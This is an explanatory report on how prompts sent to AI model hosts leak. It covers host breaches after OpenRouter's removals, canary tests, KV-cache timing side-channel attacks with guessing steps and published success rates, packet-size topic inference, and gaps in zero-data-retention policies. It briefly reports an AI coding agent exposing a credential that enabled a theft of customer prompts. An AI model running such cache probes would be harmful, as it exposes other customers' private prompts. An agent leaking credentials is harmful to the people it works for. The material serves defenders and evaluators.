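Network Security Magazine reports that OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution and will restore them if they pass validation, so the figure isn't a count of broken promises. OpenRouter is also adopting Dragos's canary tests to check where hosts forward requests. This is probably its most useful change, because an eligibility list based only on hosts' own statements would not have detected the October theft or a hidden relay. Permanent testing gives dishonest hosts a reason to learn to recognize test prompts and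 handle them more carefully than real ones, so the canaries must look like ordinary traffic.

Press accounts disagree on which hosts OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, and lists OpenRouter's statement among its sources. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* names the same three. Both draw on an article by the news site BleepingComputer, so they aren't independent confirmations. KBY Technologies and Network Security Magazine say that OpenRouter didn't name any hosts. Network Security Magazine was aware that Together AI, Phala and Novita had published disclosures, but found nothing linking them to the removals.

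The identities of the removed hosts are therefore unconfirmed. The three companies also can't be assumed to be the three hosts where Dragos found break-ins, because Novita's disclosure describes a routing mistake rather than a break-in.

### The hosts' explanations

According to ENTER.CO's summary of the companies' statements, an AI coding agent at Together AI exposed a credential for a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. An outsider used the credential to download stored samples of customers' June and July prompts to the models MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The theft was possible only because Together AI had kept the samples. ENTER.CO doesn't say whether they included ZDR requests, so the incident alone doesn't show that Together AI broke a retention promise.

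Phala said an attacker compromised a server handling requests from OpenRouter for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The dates overlap with the late-October theft that Dragos reported, but many companies were handling prompts that month, and neither Dragos nor Phala is reported to have connected the two. Shorter retention would have given little protection, because an intruder on a working server can copy each request as it arrives.

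According to ENTER.CO, the intruder at Phala obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. The affected companies also advised customers to replace any secrets that had been in their prompts, which suggests that the intruder could have read the prompts too. The account doesn't establish whether those machines were running in enclaves. If they weren't, the incident has no bearing on how well enclaves work. If they were, the likely explanation is a fault in the software inside the enclaves or in how Phala set them up, because encrypted memory doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program allowed to read it.

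Because of a configuration error, Novita sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November. MiniMax therefore processed prompts from customers who had chosen Novita. A similar error could explain why prompts sent to one company set off a scraper at another, but Novita's error doesn't show that MiniMax is the unnamed laboratory in Dragos's findings.

After an incident involving a third party, a fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completed security tests. All four companies say they are strengthening their controls and their retention or deletion policies.

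These explanations are self-reported, but they include models and dates, so customers can work out which of their own prompts were at risk. The companies also admit their own faults. None of the three explanations describes deliberate collection, and it would be unfair to group these companies with the marketplace sellers, who turned logging on to gather other people's prompts. To prevent these incidents, Together AI needed to keep less data and guard its credentials better, whereas Novita needed to check where its requests were going.

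### What a customer can check

A customer can repeat parts of Dragos's experiment on a small scale. Moore's suggestions, reported by Cybernews, include planting canaries and testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go. To test the setting, the customer sends matched requests containing canary links with the setting on and off, then compares the addresses that fetch the links. If the same unknown system appears in both groups, the setting isn't keeping requests away from it. If it appears in neither, the customer learns only that no system on the route fetched a link.

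Customers can also send their prompts through fewer intermediaries. Network Security Magazine recommends choosing specific hosts on a router instead of accepting its default pool, and keeping sensitive work off reseller marketplaces. Moore's other options are to use a first-tier provider directly or to run the model oneself, which is expensive but means no outside host can read the prompts.

Outside tests cannot confirm that a host has deleted a prompt. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from the financial-industry software foundation FINOS, therefore classifies canaries for hosted models as a detective control, meaning that they can reveal some leaks after they happen but cannot prevent them.

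#### Contracts and audits

A contract can forbid storage that nobody ever notices, which canaries can't address. It can also require the host to report a break-in, pay compensation and impose the same terms on any company to which it forwards requests. But it binds only those who sign it, and someone has to discover a violation before enforcing it. The three hosts in Dragos's study could not have reported thefts they didn't know about. Canary evidence could have given their customers grounds to ask questions.

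Auditors can search a host's systems for stored prompts, inspect who has access and trace a request from start to finish. They might have found Together AI's samples before the intruder did, and a careful check of Novita's routing at any time between late May and early November could have revealed the error. They would have been less likely to catch the October attacker, whose known thefts took place in a few short windows. Auditors also depend on the host to show them every relevant system, whereas a canary follows the route that prompts actually take.

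An evaluator with a private test has reason to combine a contract, an audit and canaries. The contract should forbid storage and undisclosed forwarding, and an auditor should check for both. The evaluator can send canary passwords by the same route throughout the test period, in separate dummy prompts, because a password beside a real question could change the model's answer. If someone uses one, the evaluator should treat every question sent by that route around that time as exposed and consider replacing it. If nobody does, the questions may still be secret, but the evaluator can't prove it to anyone who later doubts a high score.

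## What do cache timing and encrypted traffic reveal?

An attacker can learn about a prompt without obtaining a copy of it. Another customer of the same host can measure how quickly the server answers, and someone watching the network can record the size and timing of encrypted messages. Security researchers call this a side channel, because the information leaks through a by-product of the computation. Canaries and audits of stored data are unlikely to reveal the leak, since the attacker takes nothing from storage.

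### Why a server keeps keys and values

A model computes a key and a value for every token it reads. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value contains the information used from it. The model needs the keys and values of all the text so far to generate the next token. A KV cache stores them so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

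Prompt caching can reuse these results for another request because, in the models behind chatbots, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts share their first 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the time saved on an Nvidia A100 GPU. A model with 7 billion weights took 149.6 milliseconds to produce the first token of its answer when it had to process an opening of 2,119 tokens, and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was already cached.

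### How the server finds a match

vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, splits each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default. It computes a hash for each block and looks for the same hash among the blocks it has stored. Each hash after the first also takes in the previous one:

h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

H is the hash function. A block matches only if its own 16 tokens and everything before them are the same.

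Suppose customers A and B use a medical application that starts every prompt with the same 40-token instruction, followed by a patient's name and a question. Each prompt is 64 tokens long. A's request arrives first, and B then asks the same question about a different patient.

| Block | Tokens | Text in the two prompts | What the server does for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–16 | Same instruction | Reuses A's keys and values |
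| 1 | 17–32 | Same instruction | Reuses A's keys and values |
| 2 | 33–48 | End of the instruction, then different names | Computes new ones |
| 3 | 49–64 | Same question | Computes new ones, because h₃ depends on h₂ |

Suppose B wants to know whether A asked about a particular patient. B sends the instruction with that patient's name and the likely question. If the guess is right, all four blocks match and the first token arrives sooner. B can limit the answer to one token, so that the total response time is also the time to the first token.

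With only 64 tokens, the timing difference would probably be too small to notice, since each reused block saved a little under a millisecond in Addagada's measurement. B also can't simply repeat the probe, because the first attempt leaves B's own copy in the cache. The signal is much stronger if a long stretch of known text follows the guess, because a correct guess then lets the server reuse all of it.

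*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured how the timing difference between cached and uncached text varies with conditions. The difference grew with the size of the model and the length of the shared opening. It shrank on a newer GPU, which computes uncached text faster, and nearly vanished on a busy server, where queueing took up most of the response time. For a model with half a billion weights, it was negligible throughout. A quiet server running a large model is therefore the easiest target.

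### What an attacker has to guess

The attacker needs to know the exact prompt text that comes before the targeted part. How hard the attack is after that depends on whether the attacker wants to read unknown text or check a guess.

To read an unknown block of 16 tokens, the attacker has to guess all 16 correctly at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities. But some servers match one token at a time, including SGLang, another serving program, and older versions of vLLM if the operator chose blocks of one token. On these servers, the attacker can confirm the first token before guessing the second, and can use a language model to suggest likely candidates.

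Templates make guessing easier even with large blocks. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, there are 100 million possibilities. An attacker who knows the prefix that identifies the branch has between 10,000 and a million left to try, according to Addagada. Checking whether one particular account number is in the cache takes a single request.

Published attacks have recovered a lot of text under favourable conditions. The table combines figures compiled by Addagada with those compiled in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

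| Attack | What it recovered | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | User's input, template or whole prompt | 99%, 98% and 95% | Token-by-token matching; 148–306 requests per token |
| EarlyBird | Prompt text | 89% | Token-by-token matching; about 113 requests per token |
| InputSnatch | Name of a disease | 62% | Known template; realistic limits on time and number of requests |
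| InputSnatch | Description of symptoms | 13.5% | Same as above |
| InputSnatch | Legal questions in 13 fields | 43–100% | A cache that matches by meaning, not exact text |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the attackers had different starting knowledge and goals. The accounts also disagree in places. Addagada gives EarlyBird a success rate of 100% and describes PromptPeek as a timing attack. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEPRUNE*, say PromptPeek instead exploits how the server prioritizes requests that match its cache. Their description is more credible, because several of them also wrote the PromptPeek paper. It also means disguising response times might not be enough to stop the attack.

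A private test question written in free text is hard to reconstruct from a cache with 16-token blocks, but checking a suspected copy is much easier. Someone who has bought a supposedly leaked test could send its first question, with the likely instructions in front, and see whether the server has processed it recently. A match would show that somebody sharing the cache had sent the question, but not who.

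### Which hosts shared caches between customers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring without caching.

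Timing tests detected caching at eight services. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), customers in different organizations shared a cache. At OpenAI, this sharing affected a model that turns text into numerical representations for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organization.

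The audit shows that the timing signal existed, but not that anyone could have used it to read real prompts. The second account already had 95% of a very long prompt. A single response time was also an imperfect guide at most of the services, with scores ranging from 0.70 to 1 on a scale where guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

Gu and colleagues also used timing to find evidence that OpenAI's text-representation model has a design in which each token depends only on earlier ones, which OpenAI hadn't made public. They detected the model reusing cached work from a prompt's opening when the ending changed, which is possible only with this design.

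The researchers notified the affected companies in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. Pennas and colleagues describe how providers separate their caches as of 2026. OpenAI separates them by organization and warns customers that timing can be observable. Anthropic used to separate them by organization but now does so by workspace, a division within an organization. Azure separates them by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account, and Google's Vertex AI by project.

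vLLM gained an optional way to separate caches after its developers acknowledged the timing leak as a security flaw, CVE-2025-46570. By default, though, it still separates nothing. A host that runs vLLM without changing this setting may be sharing a cache among all its customers. Pennas and colleagues don't cover Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity or Replicate, so customers of those services would need to ask, or repeat the audit with the code that Gu and colleagues released.

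A gateway can undo the protection of separate caches for each organization if it sends all its customers' requests through one account. The host then treats those customers as a single organization and lets them share a cache, so they could use response times to learn about one another's prompts.

### Separate caches and secret salts

The most direct defence is a separate cache for each customer, but the server then has to compute and store the same prompt opening again for every customer who uses it. The amount of extra work depends on how much customers' prompts overlap. In three collections of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, between 9% and 63% of the cached material could be reused across users.

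A server can create this separation by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the first block's hash:

h₀ = H(salt, block 0)

vLLM's option adds the salt to the first hash, and every later hash depends on that one, so two customers' hashes never match if their salts differ, even when they send identical text. Each request includes the salt as a field, so the protection depends on the operator or application supplying a different, secret salt for each customer.

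In August 2026 Addagada proposed that the server derive the salt itself from the customer's authenticated identity and a key that only the server holds, which would tie each cache entry to the requester. In simulations, this reduced the success rate of all three published attacks from 100% to 0%. Addagada notes that both figures follow from how the simulation was built, so the evidence for the method is the mathematical argument that different salts produce different hashes.

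Under the proposal, the server could also recover some of the lost speed by leaving the common opening unsalted and adding the salt at the first block containing private text. In the medical example, A and B would still share blocks 0 and 1 but nothing after them. Addagada estimates that this would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were common, and about 63% if 1,500 were. Nobody has measured this in a working system, and vLLM doesn't yet let operators choose where the salt goes.

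Someone also has to decide where the private text begins. Addagada says the modified scheme leaves no timing signal between customers, but that is true only if the opening text isn't secret. An attacker could still probe a company's confidential instructions, or the instructions at the start of a private test, if the server treated them as common text.

Neither form of salting works for caches that match by meaning, because different salts don't make two similar questions less similar. These caches need a separate index for each customer. They usually store finished answers, so a gateway that uses one needs to separate customers itself, whatever the host does.

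### Sharing only part of the cache

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to keep the sharing that seems harmless. It treats every new block as private until a detector clears it. The detector first applies simple rules to find things like phone numbers, then uses a small language model to check the text. The main model handles only the cases where the small model is unsure, which are fewer than 8% of requests. These checks run in the background, so customers don't wait for them.

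SafeKV can still share private text by mistake. When Pennas and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, their version left about 3% of prompts with sensitive content unprotected. It missed "I pick up insulin weekly", for example, which implies a medical condition without naming one. SafeKV also monitors reuse for suspicious patterns and makes the affected blocks private again, but an attacker checking a single guess may have the answer before SafeKV reacts.

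Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity to work without reading the text. It records which customer created each cache entry. When a second customer reuses someone else's entries, CacheSolidarity marks the last entry the two share. Other customers can then reuse entries up to the marked one, but not the creator's private entries after it.

In the medical example, B's request would cause CacheSolidarity to mark block 1. A third customer who guessed the name of A's patient would then get no faster response, because reuse would stop at that block. But if that customer had guessed correctly before anyone else reused A's entries, the whole prompt would have matched. CacheSolidarity also can't protect a secret in the first block. Pennas and colleagues estimate that about 4% of sensitive prompts remain exposed in one of these two ways. That average offers less reassurance to someone whose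 question may already have leaked, because an attacker who has a copy needs only one correct guess.

CachePrune, from Wu and colleagues, removes the tokens that a detector marks as sensitive and lets other customers reuse the passages between them, even at a different position in a prompt. In tests with an attacker who could send unlimited probes, none of the marked tokens leaked directly, but the attacker could infer some from the surrounding text, recovering 2.2% exactly and 6.4% in meaning. The method does not protect sensitive tokens that the detector misses.

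Reusing a passage in a new position also changes the model's calculations slightly. CachePrune recomputes a quarter of the reused tokens to limit the effect, but scores still fell on two of the three test datasets, from 0.30 to 0.28 and from 0.25 to 0.23. A drop of that size could affect an evaluation that compares two similar models. Ordinary prompt caching avoids this problem because it reuses exactly the results the model would have computed.

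SafeKV and CachePrune's standard settings are also a poor fit for private tests because their detectors look mainly for personal information. A chemistry test question usually contains none, so they would probably treat it as safe to share. CachePrune has a stricter setting that keeps everything the user writes private, which would protect the question if the host turned it on.

### What the defences cost

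The researchers used different models, workloads and baselines, so the figures below show the rough size of each cost and don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Time to first token | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per customer | 2–39% longer than with full sharing on two Llama models; 118% longer in chats with DeepSeek-R1 | Another copy of common text for each customer |
| Salt in the first block | About 0.001 milliseconds to compute; otherwise as for separate caches | As for separate caches |
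| Salt where private text begins | Estimated 41 milliseconds, against 33 with full sharing and 150 with no cached text | One copy of the common opening |
| SafeKV | 34% longer than with full sharing in chats with DeepSeek-R1 | About 2.6 GB if the detector runs on the same GPU |
| CacheSolidarity | Within about 5–10% of full sharing on average | 32 bytes per cache entry |
| CachePrune | Up to 4.5 times faster than with no sharing | Stored passages, plus a small index |

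CachePrune's speed-up is probably the least representative figure. Wu and colleagues tested CachePrune on pairs of requests that were identical except for the sensitive words, and compared it with a server that reused nothing, even for the same customer. Most hosts already let customers reuse their own text, so their speed-up would be smaller.

Hosts could also delay cached responses so that they take as long as uncached ones. Chu and colleagues argue that this would remove most of the benefit of caching, because response times for uncached prompts vary widely. The delay would have to be long enough to match the slower ones.

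Full separation is the better choice for a private test because the lost speed usually matters little. An evaluator can get much of the same protection without the host's help by putting a long random string at the very start of every prompt. An attacker would have to guess the string before any later text could match. If the evaluator uses the same string throughout a test run, the run can still reuse its own cache. But the string could slightly change the model's answers, so the evaluator should check for that first.

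### What packet sizes disclose

None of these defences protects against someone who watches the connection between a customer and a host. TLS hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted version is longer than the original by a roughly constant amount. Chat services usually stream an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so an observer sees the size and timing of each piece, rather than the single total size they would see if the host sent the answer all at once.

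In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that series reveals a conversation's topic. They assumed an observer who can record traffic but not decrypt or alter it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

The researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and generated 100 ways of asking about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to make every request unique, so that caching wouldn't distort the timing. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and the intervals between packets. They kept 20 phrasings out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognize new wording.

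The score exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms. It was about 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and about 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models. These scores may be lower because the two services send more tokens in each packet, which gives an observer less detail.

#### How far the accuracy carries over

Because real traffic contains many more unrelated conversations, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the target topic. For 17 models, they calculated that an observer could find 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

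That projection is uncertain. If the observer found 10% of the target conversations and wrongly flagged just one in 100,000 unrelated ones, half of the alarms would be false at a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each target. The researchers had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, too few to measure an error rate that low. All 100 phrasings of the target also ask nearly the same question and probably get similar answers, so recognizing a broad subject such as politics could be harder.

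The main result is still convincing because the classifiers worked on new phrasings and across many companies' models. Accuracy also improved with more training data, and a government or internet provider could collect far more than the researchers did.

The attack could reveal the subject of an evaluator's test, but it doesn't recover the questions. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that estimates the length of each token from packet sizes and uses a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences of the answer. If the answer restates the question, this earlier attack could expose part of the question too.

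#### Padding and its limits

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences that a host can use: adding random padding to each message so that its size reveals less about the text, sending several tokens together, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. They told the model companies about the problem before publishing and worked with them on initial countermeasures.

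Padding messages hides their sizes but doesn't change the time between packets. For GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, classifiers scored 91% using sizes alone and 84% using timing alone, so even perfect padding would have left much of the signal in place.

A simpler option for evaluators is to turn streaming off, because an automated test rarely needs to show answers as they appear. An observer then sees only the total size and total time of each response, though these can still reveal a little. Another attack that McDonald and Bar Or describe estimates the number of tokens in an answer from the total response time, and uses that number to infer, for example, which language the model was translating into.

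## How does deleting data on a schedule limit exposure?

Packet sizes and response times give an outsider hints about a prompt. An intruder who reaches a host's storage gets the text itself, and the amount depends largely on how long the host keeps it. If a host receives the same number of prompts every day and deletes each one at the same age, the number in storage settles at:

backlog = daily volume × retention period

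A host that receives one million prompts a day and stores each for 30 days holds 30 million prompts that an intruder could read at any time. At the same rate, a cache that deletes each entry after five minutes holds about 3,500, because five minutes is 1/288 of a day.

An intruder who stays also copies new prompts as they arrive:

prompts exposed = daily volume × (retention period + length of the break-in)

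If a system handles one million prompts a day, an intruder with two days of access could read 32 million prompts under 30-day storage and about two million under a five-minute cache. The shorter period makes the backlog 8,640 times smaller but the two-day total only 16 times smaller, because deletion doesn't stop the intruder from copying new prompts as they arrive. After a 60-day break-in, the totals would be 90 million and 60 million. Earlier deletion would have prevented the theft at Together AI, but not the one at Phala.

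An evaluator usually cares about one test rather than the total. Suppose the evaluator sends the whole test at one moment, and a two-day break-in starts at a random time within a year. The intruder gets the test if the break-in is under way when the test arrives or begins before the host deletes it. The chance of this is the retention period in days plus two, divided by 365.

| Retention period | Prompts in storage | Prompts exposed in a two-day break-in | Chance that the break-in exposes the test |
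|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,500 | 2.0 million | 0.5% |
| 24 hours | 1 million | 3 million | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 30 million | 32 million | 8.8% |
| 90 days | 90 million | 92 million | 25% |

These figures are upper limits, since an intruder may reach only the storage or only the live traffic. They also assume that the evaluator runs the test once. If the evaluator reruns it every 30 days, a new copy arrives as the old one expires, so the host always has the questions.

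Scheduled deletion helps much less with weights. A host can delete old checkpoints and spare copies, but it needs the current model file every day.

### How a host deletes data

A cache normally stores an expiry time with each entry and stops using the entry after that time, but the data may stay in place until the server needs the space. Data can also remain in GPU memory after use. A serving program typically reserves a large area of this memory at startup and assigns pieces of it to each request. When a request ends, the program marks its pieces as free without wiping them, so the keys and values remain until another request overwrites them. That could take much longer on a quiet server than on a busy one. The host could wipe each piece immediately, but this would slow it somewhat. Wiping can also miss some of the text, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with main memory.

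Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, writes for OpenRouter that servers move cached keys and values to main memory when the GPU's memory fills up, and that most commercial hosts also move them to solid-state drives (SSDs). Unlike main memory, SSDs keep their contents when the power goes off. They also tend to write new data to a fresh location, so overwriting an entry may leave the original on the drive.

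To remove a prompt from a log, the host has to find every system that received the log, such as a search index or an error-reporting tool. Replicas, the live copies that keep a service running if one machine fails, normally repeat each deletion within seconds. A replica that was offline during the deletion may still contain the prompt when it comes back online.

Backups can keep data well past its deletion date. Suppose a host deletes prompts after 30 days but keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The last backup containing a given prompt is made about 30 days after the prompt arrives, so a copy survives until about day 120. If the host receives a million prompts a day, someone who can read the backups has access to about 120 million prompts, rather than 30 million.

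#### Destroying the key

A host can avoid searching for all these copies by encrypting the data and later destroying the key. It could encrypt each day's prompts with a new key and store the keys separately from the backups. After 30 days, it would destroy that day's key, making every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on backups and in parts of an SSD that the host can't overwrite.

The host should change keys often. If it used one key for a month, it couldn't destroy that key until the month's last prompt was 30 days old. By then the first prompt would be almost 60 days old.

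Destroying an encryption key does not make the data unreadable if another copy of the key survives, perhaps in a backup of the key server or in the memory of a running program. It also does not affect text that a program has already decrypted and written somewhere else.

Destroying a customer-managed key affects only the data encrypted under it. Google doesn't support customer-managed keys for its durable cache, which stores key-value data on disk, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. These keys also don't protect Google's abuse-monitoring logs, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. A customer who destroyed its key would still have to wait up to 24 hours for the cached data to disappear, and up to 90 days for any flagged prompts in the logs.

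### Evidence of deletion

Since a host has no way to prove that it kept no copy, most of the evidence available to outsiders concerns settings and procedures.

A customer can test whether a host still uses a piece of data. If a request for a deleted file returns an error, the service can no longer find the file. Researchers detect caching by timing responses, and a customer can test expiry the same way by sending a long prompt, waiting until the stated lifetime has passed and sending it again. A slow response suggests that the server no longer reuses the cached entry, though the data may still be in memory.

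Some hosts let customers check their settings. Google Cloud provides a command that shows whether a project has memory caching, durable caching or neither. For OpenAI models on Google's platform, the model's page shows a banner when zero data retention is active. Either check would reveal a setting that someone forgot to change, but not a server that fails to apply the setting.

OpenAI says that independent parties regularly audit its infrastructure and that its practices align with several standards, including SOC 2 Type 2. Under that standard, an auditor tests a company's controls over a period of time. The auditor could discover that a deletion program had stopped running, but would be less likely to find a single forgotten copy, because auditors usually examine samples.

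Customer-managed keys provide somewhat better evidence if the customer also runs the key service. The customer can then see in the service's log when the host requests the key, and can refuse later requests. However, the customer can't tell from the log whether the host saved plaintext while it had access.

### What zero data retention leaves out

A host that never stores a prompt has no backlog to delete. Dragos's tests suggest that some hosts break their ZDR promises. Even when a host keeps its promise, the protection depends on which features and models the customer uses. The table lists data that ZDR doesn't cover or that is stored unless the customer takes extra steps.

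| Company | Data | How long it can remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saved conversations and agent data | Until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI | Responses generated in the background | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI | Audio responses | 1 hour |
| Anthropic | Batch jobs | 29 days |
| Anthropic | Data from running code on Anthropic's machines | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompts and responses flagged by safety systems | Up to 2 years |
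| Google | Queries for answers based on Google Search | Up to 3 days |
| Google | Sessions with its Deep Research agent | 7 days |
| Google | Prompts and responses for answers based on Google Maps | 30 days |

OpenAI grants zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers it approves. It also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which a customer could easily confuse with ZDR. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but still lets features save it. For example, the Responses endpoint still stores its data for at least 30 days by default unless the customer turns storage off. ZDR turns it off automatically. OpenAI keeps items saved through the older Assistants feature until the customer deletes them, and then for another 30 days.

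Anthropic's ZDR arrangement doesn't stop a customer from using features that store data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a batch job from a ZDR customer goes through normally, and Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. Its stricter arrangement for medical data rejects most requests that use an excluded feature. ZDR also doesn't cover questions that an evaluator tries out in the playground on Anthropic's website. Anthropic requires 30-day storage for some models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so they aren't available under ZDR without special permission.

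Even a small exception to a deletion schedule can create a large backlog if the retention period is long. If a host received a million prompts a day, flagged one in a thousand and kept each flagged prompt for two years, it would accumulate 730,000 prompts, about 210 times as many as in the five-minute cache. The safety system would have flagged them for their sensitive subjects, so they could well include questions from a private test on dangerous chemistry.

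Another exception affects tests that require answers in a fixed format. Anthropic caches the format's description for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under ZDR. If that description lists the possible answers, they are cached too. Each use restarts the 24 hours, so a test that runs every day would keep them in the cache indefinitely.

ZDR also doesn't apply to what the customer's own software saves. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stores session transcripts in plaintext on the user's machine.

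On Google Cloud, the customer has to avoid the features in the table and turn off storage in the Interactions endpoint, where it is on by default. Google may also keep prompts flagged as suspicious for up to 90 days, although customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. A customer with OpenAI's approval for ZDR must apply for ZDR again when using OpenAI's models through Google. Otherwise, Google keeps logs of the prompts and responses for up to 30 days, even if the customer marks each request as not to be stored.

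#### Images that may show child abuse

OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the law requires the company to report apparent abuse material, so a customer can't negotiate this exception away. A false alarm could leave harmless images in storage, such as medical photographs from a private test.

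OpenRouter announced that it would begin screening every request, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic, on 27 October 2026. It may keep flagged content for human review and reporting, and for longer where the law requires.

#### OpenRouter's settings

A ZDR setting at OpenRouter restricts which hosts can receive a request. The customer must also choose whether to allow hosts with "Safety Retention", which may keep prompts from any request to prevent abuse. By default, OpenRouter allows these hosts for customers who open an account themselves and excludes them for enterprise customers. An individual evaluator who turns on ZDR and changes nothing else could therefore send test questions to a host that stores them. This risk has applied to Google's models on its Vertex service since 18 October 2026, and Google may keep flagged prompts there for up to 90 days.

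The ZDR setting doesn't cover most plugins and tools, such as web search. Customers can also connect accounts they hold with a host and declare that those accounts have ZDR, but OpenRouter doesn't verify the declaration.

OpenRouter doesn't delete activity logs on request and has no plans to do so. Its policy is not to keep the text of zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests unless the customer chooses storage or the abuse exception applies, so the logs for those requests presumably contain only metadata. Metadata could still reveal when an evaluator ran a test and on which model.

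### Does a cache count as retention?

Prompt caching is the least settled part of ZDR. OpenAI and Google delete cached keys and values within 24 hours, whether they are in memory or on disk. Anthropic keeps them in memory until the cache's lifetime ends. Infron's *Prompt Caching*, documentation from a company that sells access to models, lists cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour. Writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the base fee, compared with 1.25 times for the five-minute cache, so a customer who chooses the shorter lifetime also saves money.

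Clark argues that automatic caching isn't retention because the cache should contain only keys and values and a one-way hash of the prompt. He says the large cloud companies confirmed that they don't write the text itself to SSDs. He also argues that an SSD beside the GPU adds little risk compared with main memory, since hosts usually encrypt the SSD. At the time, Google treated automatic caching as retention. It now tells customers whose policies forbid storage on disk to turn off durable caching for its Gemini models, but it uses a memory cache for OpenAI models under zero data retention (ZDR).

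Google's caution about disks is better supported. Clark himself acknowledges recent work that casts doubt on the assumption that nobody can turn keys and values back into text. If an intruder can do that, a 24-hour cache adds as many as a million prompts to the backlog in the example, whatever the host calls it. Clark is right that most customers who ask for ZDR probably don't want to lose caching, but an evaluator with a private test might reasonably choose to give it up.

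### When a court suspends deletion

In 2025 a court overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organizations had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's responses as evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and a few days later she refused to reconsider. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, note that the order included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete. Willison pointed out that it also covered temporary chats and responses to paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

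According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt from the data preservation order. API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve. Other customers who relied on 30-day deletion were not exempt.

The parties later agreed to end the order, and the judge approved their agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the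 news organizations had identified. The agreement sets no date for deleting any of this data.

The order was in force for 136 days. A host that received one million prompts a day and stored them for 30 days would have held 136 million preserved prompts by the end, on top of its usual 30 million. The oldest would have dated from mid-April, because prompts from then were due for deletion when the order began. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the data it still held in October 2025 came from April to September. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access that data.

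Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. This is harder when a host deletes data by destroying an encryption key that customers share. If one daily key protects every customer's prompts and the host has a legal duty to preserve one customer's data, it must keep that key unless it first copies that customer's records elsewhere. Separate keys for each customer would avoid the problem.

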